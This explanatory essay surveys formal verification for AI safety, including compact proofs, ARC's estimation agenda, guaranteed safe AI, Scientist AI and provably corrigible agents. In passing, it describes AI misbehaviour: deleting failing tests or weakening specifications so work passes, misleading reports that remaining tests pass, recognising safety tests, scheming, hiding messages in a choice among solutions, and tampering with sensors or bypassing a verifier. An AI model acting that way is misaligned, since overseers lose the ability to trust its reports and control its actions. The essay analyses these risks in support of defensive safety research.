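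Researchers have begun to prove facts about the internal workings of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees about attention in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The guarantees show that a finding about where the model directs its attention still holds when the input changes slightly. Proving this for the first layer takes about a second per example. The guarantees don't cover the model's output.

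*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main verification methods still work only for small networks, and that most defences for language models, including RLHF, have no provable guarantees. But it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

Developers could also train networks to be easier to verify, but so far this has made them less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained in this way on small pictures of ten kinds of object, gets 57.2% of them right, while ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of the same pictures right. Alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the first classifier stays right under changes of up to 8/255 for only 35.5% of the pictures. For language models, a developer might limit how quickly the output can change as the input changes. *From Transformers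 to Weighted Automata* argues that this would stop a model from switching its attention sharply, which it needs to do to carry out exact procedures.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most of these tools don't use any understanding of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to gain that understanding first and use it in the proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their proofs give a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, not just those close to one example.

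The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 17 million. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out what the networks had learned. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The network then copies that number to its output. The order of the numbers has little effect.

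With this explanation, the proof can avoid running most of the sequences. It can bound the effect of order instead of trying every order. It can also consider just the largest number, the last number and one possible competitor at a time, which leaves at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000. The reduction would be much greater for longer sequences. Ten numbers would give about 10¹⁸ sequences but still only about 262,000 combinations.

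Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table compares three of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs gives a much weaker guarantee, although the networks are just as accurate as before. An explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. For example, suppose 100 such effects each move the result up or down by 0.01. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues consider this the key challenge for the method, since worst-case errors can grow quickly from one part of a network to the next.

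Researchers can also use the method to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how an accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simple one gives a shorter proof. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues studied small networks that had learned a tiny task, combining rearrangements of five objects. Their proof was only three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

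### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to avoid the worst-case assumption by estimating instead of proving. In the example with 100 small effects, ARC would estimate a total of about 0.1 unless it found a reason for the effects to push in the same direction. Such an estimate can be wrong, but it should come with an explanation of how the network produces its outputs.

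In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can, according to its *Competing with sampling*. The work rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's research, the principle is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to do at least as well.

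Analyzing a network's structure could help most with rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests without a failure, but the network's structure might reveal the danger even if no failure occurs. In early experiments, methods that used the network's internal structure beat simple sampling. The researchers have since moved to simpler networks with random parameters, where the theory is easier to develop.

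The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out the longer-term plan, in which developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and keep training it until the estimate is acceptably low. Errors in the estimate have to be hard to exploit, because training would otherwise reward the model for exploiting them. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, and nobody has one for most of what people care about.

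Critics doubt that the explanations, which can't cover every detail of a large model, would include what matters most. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation would have to reliably include any scheming (a model's hidden pursuit of its own goals), even though scheming may not affect how well the model does its tasks. A commenter who has returned to the centre replied that its answers were much clearer in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting. The centre's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

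*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops a method for proving that the probability of a rare unsafe output is below some limit. This is a weaker guarantee than a proof that such an output is impossible.

### Verified software

Ordinary software is easier to verify than neural networks because people design it and can explain what each part is for. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware). In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its code does what its formal specification requires.

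The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. At that rate, one person verifies about two lines of code per working day. The proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, worked correctly.

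Few companies would pay ten times as much to verify a program as to write it, so formal verification has been most common where a fault could be disastrous, as in railway signalling and aircraft.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can reduce this cost because a checker such as Lean accepts only valid steps, whoever wrote them. An AI system can fail thousands of times with little harm, and people can trust a proof that passes without trusting the system that wrote it. This is a big advantage over a safety test, which a model may pass only because it recognises the test.

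Progress has been especially fast in mathematics. In January 2024, Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich set the goal of a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. After 18 months, volunteers had made partial progress. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent, Gauss, had finished the proof in three weeks. People already knew the mathematics, and the work was to put it in a form that Lean could check. By October 2026, AI systems could also find results themselves, as with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

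Progress on software is more uneven. *ConVer* (2026) uses language models to write contracts, which state what each part of a program needs and what it guarantees in return. A separate tool then tries to prove that the program is correct. On 11 difficult small programs, the method succeeded with six or seven, depending on the model. The best result matched that of the same method set up by hand. On another 24 programs, it raised the success rate from 42% to as much as 62%. The method failed with every model on four of the small programs, which had complicated relationships between their parts.

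*ConVer* tested fairly small, cheap models, so stronger ones would probably do better. In a more ambitious experiment in early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

If proofs were easier to write, verification could become a normal part of writing software, including the software that confines and monitors AI agents. This would help less with neural networks, where much of the work is calculating bounds for enormous numbers of cases, and better proof-writing doesn't remove those cases. AI could still help by finding explanations of the kind that Gross and colleagues found by hand.

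### Someone still has to state the right property

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated property, but people have to decide whether they want that property. Suppose the formal specification for a program that sorts a list requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. To rule that program out, the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

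An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by weakening the specification, just as a coding agent can delete a failing test. People therefore need to read the specification themselves, or at least its main property. They can usually leave the intermediate steps to the AI, because a wrong step makes the proof fail.

People relying on a proof also need to know which parts of the program it covers. After Claude's version of zlib appeared, a programmer tested it with many automatically generated files. He found a crash in a part that nobody had verified and a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, though the theorem about compression was still true.

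Some important properties are easy to state. "This program never reads outside its memory" means that for every input and every step *t*,

if the program reads address *a* at step *t*, then *a* is in *M*ₜ,

where *M*ₜ is the memory that the program may use at that step. Every term refers to something definite in the computer, so two engineers who disagree about whether a program has broken the rule can look at its record and find out.

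"This assistant never deceives" has no comparable definition. If it meant "the assistant believes everything it states", a proof would need a mathematical definition of what a neural network believes. Even the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested can't reliably establish what a network believes. The rule would also forbid the assistant from writing fiction, yet allow it to mislead people with true statements. For example, an agent that has deleted the failing tests can truthfully report that all remaining tests pass. Whether that deceives the user depends on what the user already knows and takes the report to mean.

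The engineer could instead train a second network to recognise deception, then prove that the assistant never writes anything the second network would flag. This property is at least precise, but as with the judge function that Melo and colleagues proposed, the guarantee would depend on how reliable the judge is.

A narrower rule, such as "the agent can't make a payment without a person's approval", is much easier to prove because it concerns only the payment software. However, the model could still mislead the person who approves the payment.

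## Can a whole AI system be built with a safety proof?

Engineers can prove that some AI systems in narrow domains will stay within safe limits, as long as the mathematical model of the system's surroundings is accurate. Nobody knows how to do this for a general-purpose assistant.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs for such systems, which they call guaranteed safe AI. The designs have three parts:

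- A **world model** predicts how the AI system's actions will affect its surroundings.
- A **formal specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** certifies that the probability of breaking the specification is low enough.

With *W* for the world model, *S* for the specification and *δ* for the highest acceptable risk, the verifier has to establish that

*P*_W(the system breaks *S*) ≤ *δ*.

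The subscript matters because the world model's probability may differ from the true one. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe according to the model will actually be safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. When *ε* is 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps, and it falls further as the system runs longer.

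The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. The verifier can check each action the network proposes and let only approved actions take effect, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network's billions of parameters.

### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each column of the table has its own scale.

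| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges decide what is safe | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against some that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
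| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit | A search that also uses the system's internal states |
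| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, concentrating on likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to understand |

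Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or higher, but most safety tests of frontier models are at levels 1 to 4. A better verifier can't make up for a poor world model, because even a level 10 proof could rest on a simulator that nobody understands.

### A power-grid controller

The frequency of Britain's electricity supply should stay close to 50 Hz, with legal limits of 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. Suppose an AI system adjusts power stations and batteries once a minute. In this much simplified example, *x* is the current difference from 50 Hz, *u* is the change the system proposes, and *d* is the change caused by unpredictable supply and demand.

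- **World model:** The next difference will be *x* + *u* + *d*. The disturbance *d* is between −0.1 and 0.1 Hz, except with a probability of at most 1 in 10 million each minute.
- **Specification:** The difference must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 Hz.
- **Verifier:** It approves *u* only if *x* + *u* is between −0.4 and 0.4 Hz.

After an approved action, a normal disturbance can increase the difference from 50 Hz to at most 0.5 Hz, so the grid stays within its limits. If the verifier rejects an action, a simple backup controller moves the frequency towards 50 Hz instead. The backup only needs to be able to change the frequency by 0.1 Hz, which is enough to reduce the difference from 0.5 to 0.4 Hz. A safe action is therefore always available, and the same argument applies the next minute.

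Only an unusually large disturbance can make the system violate the specification. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the probability of this in a day is at most 1,440 in 10 million, or about 1 in 7,000. Over a year the limit rises to about 5%. The operator could approve the system for only one day at a time. This wouldn't reduce the yearly risk by itself, but it would give engineers regular chances to correct the world model.

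The proof holds even if the AI system is trying to cause a blackout, as long as it can act only by proposing *u*. It no longer holds if the system can tamper with the frequency sensor or bypass the verifier, or if a new kind of power station causes larger disturbances than the engineers allowed for. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

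### Why this fails for a general assistant

If a user asked an assistant how to answer an angry email from a colleague, the world model would have to predict what the user would do with the advice and how the colleague would react.

People are too complicated to predict exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the proof to hold for a range of possible behaviour. In the grid example, the verifier can allow for every disturbance up to 0.1 Hz and still approve useful actions. But if the user and the colleague might do anything, no answer is provably harmless, and the verifier has to reject every answer. Engineers could assume a narrower range of behaviour, but a manipulative assistant might choose its words to provoke a reaction outside that range.

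The specification is just as difficult. People disagree about what counts as harm, and the harm from a piece of advice can depend on facts the assistant doesn't know. A rule against advice the assistant *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. Engineers could use something easier to measure, such as whether people like the advice, but a system trained on that measure might learn to flatter users.

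The assistant also lacks a good backup. It can refuse to answer, but that could be dangerous in a medical emergency, and it can't take back advice that someone has already followed.

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight possible applications, which vary enormously in difficulty. A system that translates a program from C to Rust needs a world model of only the program's possible inputs and what attackers can do. A medical system would need a model of the human body, and one for stabilising the climate would need a model of how the climate responds to intervention.

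### Provably safe systems

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building computers and machines entirely from parts with safety proofs, starting with the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore also prove that basic components such as sensors and memory meet their specifications or reveal any tampering.

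In this scheme, a powerful AI system could design a program or machine, but it would have to supply a proof that the design met the specification. A much simpler program would check the proof before anyone used the design. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that are easier to verify. AI could write these programs or extract them from what a neural network has learned.

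Some of their goals are modest, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or an AI chip that works only in permitted places. These goals don't require a general definition of harm.

### A limit on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how an AI system could act cautiously even if it doesn't know which world model is right. The method considers many world models and calculates how plausible each one is given the evidence. For each action, it multiplies each model's plausibility by the probability of harm that the model predicts. It then uses the model with the highest product to estimate the action's risk of harm.

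In this invented example, the method would choose theory B.

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The method's estimate is therefore 20%, whereas an average weighted by plausibility would be only 2.8%. If C is true, even 20% is far too low. But with enough independent observations from the same source, the true theory becomes plausible enough that the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

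This result holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers, and it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Calculating every theory's exact plausibility is impractical for a realistic world model. Bengio and colleagues prove a related result for observations that aren't independent, but its limit holds only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally loosens the limit.

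### Scientist AI

In later work, Bengio tries to make the harm-estimating system trustworthy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the main component of Scientist AI, a "Predictor" that estimates the probability that a statement is true but has no goals of its own.

Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. First, its data would record that a certain person made a claim at a certain time, and the truth of the claim would be a separate question. An ordinary language model instead learns to imitate what people write, including their efforts to persuade. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, which rules out much of the reinforcement learning that developers use to train agents.

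A separate agent could still act, with the Predictor as its safeguard. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The safeguard then compares the probability of harm if the system acts, *p*₁, with the probability if it does nothing, *p*₀. It blocks the action if

ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) > *α*,

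where *α* is a limit that people set. If the patch raised the probability of harm from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the left-hand side would be about 6.9.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To be dangerous, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As with failures of several safeguards on one model, such coordinated errors are extremely unlikely if the errors are independent but much more likely if they share a cause. The proof therefore depends on training not favouring coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that it won't, because training never rewards the Predictor for influencing the world.

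The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people deliberately misusing accurate predictions. Bengio and colleagues also specify what preparing the training data must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for doing it.

### Provably corrigible agents

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2025, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposed building such an agent with five separate scores: for deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. He weights the scores so that each one outweighs all the less important ones combined.

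For example, suppose obeying an order to stop is worth 100 points, and everything else combined is worth at most 10. An agent that ignored the order would lose 100 points and gain at most 10, so it would stop even if it was about to finish a valuable task. Training that combines all of a developer's aims into one score does not guarantee this.

Nayebi proves that an agent maximising these scores is corrigible in a simple game with an off switch. He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If the agent's learned scores and its planning are only slightly wrong, the probability that it breaks a safety rule stays below a calculable limit. He also proves that no procedure can always decide whether an agent will remain corrigible after an attacker has modified it, for much the same reason as in Rice's theorem. However, a procedure can check this for a limited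 number of steps.

The theorem assumes that the learned scores stay accurate in new situations, which is hard to ensure. If the agent doesn't recognise an order as an order, the 100 points don't help. Today's frontier models also aren't built to maximise a known set of scores, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

| Proposal | What the proof would establish | What it mainly depends on |
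|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems | A machine and its software meet their specification, even if an untrusted AI system designed them | An accurate description of the machine and its possible attackers |
| Bengio and colleagues' limit on harm | With enough data, the estimated risk is at least as high as the true risk | The true theory being among those considered |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | Training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger | Training not favouring coordinated errors |
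| Nayebi's corrigible agents | The agent is unlikely to resist correction | Accurate scores and good planning |

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, points out that nobody has comparable proofs for existing technology. Drones don't come with a proof that they can't crash, although such a proof would be very valuable. Engineers did use formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of certain faults, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

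Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has replied that engineers already use similar methods in aviation and railways, and that a guarantee can limit the probability of harm without promising complete safety. Her reply answers the objection that the approach promises certainty, but it doesn't provide the missing precedent. She accepts that existing verified systems took a great deal of work and are simpler than the ones she hopes for.

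Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the world well enough. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a DNA sequence's effects on a human body over several years to prove that it is harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann responds that a model can be reliable without being precise. An engineer may need to know only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not what it will be. Similarly, she suggests, researchers could check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, without predicting how the illness would develop. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and she acknowledges that it is still too difficult. Omohundro proposes a simpler solution. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and engineers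 would prove that the machine can't make any others.

Omohundro's version answers the objection because the proof covers only the machine. But the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers couldn't make a new one until the board had approved it. In Ammann's version, a full simulation may be unnecessary, but nobody has yet shown that the simpler check works.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic engineer when he made this criticism, thinks useful upper bounds on risk are achievable only in well-understood, closed domains. An upper bound of 100% on the probability of harm is always correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a system. He complains that supporters of safety guarantees discuss narrow systems when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when explaining why they are needed.

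Ammann largely accepts the limitation. She thinks natural language is too open-ended for the approach to suit chatbots, and she recommends it for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. She hopes that many narrow applications will together cover a lot of useful work and protect critical infrastructure. That is a good reason to fund the research, but she concedes Hatfield-Dodds's point about general assistants and doesn't estimate how much of the economy the narrow applications could cover.

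Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring a system would be pointless if its developer really had a guarantee. Ammann has the better argument here, because the proof for the grid controller assumes a limit on disturbances, and monitoring can reveal that the assumption is wrong. But for the same reason, the word "guarantee" can easily mislead people who don't know about the assumption.

Even a correct solution could be dangerous if an AI system chose among correct solutions to send a hidden message. If 1,024 solutions meet the specification, the choice between them can carry 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give that solution or decline to answer. This works for problems with one right answer, but most requests to an assistant have many right answers.

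Dickson's remaining objections are about timing and trust. He expects AI to help with proofs, but doubts it will help enough with world models and specifications before superintelligence arrives. AI systems have since proved major mathematical results and verified useful software, so writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. There is much less evidence that AI can produce reliable models of people or societies.

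He also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann's reply proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, but *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 plan for a British research programme, still lists the problem as needing further work.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about modelling more generally by arguing that if nobody can predict an AI system's effects well enough for a proof, no other method can ensure its safety either. They also think that an AI system that could carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that people can't check. They acknowledge that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would probably be hard to interpret and would itself amount to a general AI system.

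### Safeguarded AI and LawZero

The British programme, also called Safeguarded AI, has been the main attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple launched it at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with £59 million in funding, and it runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

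By April 2025, ARIA had chosen nine teams to work on numerical safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools that help people and AI agents write and check proofs.

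ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme was based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including one on containing AI agents. The existing projects on physical systems will continue to their planned end.

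ARIA gives other reasons for these changes, so they don't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But they make the programme less likely to provide the large demonstration critics have asked for. Research on the underlying theory continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes its aim as a language for world models, specifications, and proofs that a controller meets its specification within a given model.

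The programme also still needs alignment. People don't have to trust the AI agents that write the proofs, but Ammann lists how much the agents can contribute as an open question, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

The safety argument for Scientist AI is more developed than the system itself. Bengio started LawZero, the organisation developing it, in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says philanthropic donors gave LawZero $40 million in initial funding. LawZero's *Research* still describes the main uses of Scientist AI, such as overseeing agents and contributing to scientific discoveries, as things it expects in the future. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

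### Would a frontier developer use such a design?

No frontier developer has announced a design of this kind for its main models. The biggest reason is that a proof requires a specification and a world model that cover the task, while customers pay for models that can handle requests the developer never anticipated. A company could verify a separate system for each narrow task, but that would be a very different product.

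Scientist AI is meant to be more general, but even preference training conflicts with its design, because that training rewards a model for how its answers affect the people who rate them. A developer could add a separate agent and use the Predictor to check its actions, but would then have to pay for both.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the alignment tax of guaranteed safe AI to fall over time, because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for new models. This is plausible in narrow domains. For example, the verifier for the power grid wouldn't have to change if the operator replaced the AI system with a more capable one. But there is no adequate specification to reuse for a general assistant.

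Frontier developers are more likely to adopt parts of the approach than all of it. In 2025 Dalrymple suggested that they could use ARIA's free tools to train their models to write verified software, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. Developers could also verify the software that confines their agents, though this wouldn't show whether an agent's advice was honest or its work free of sabotage.
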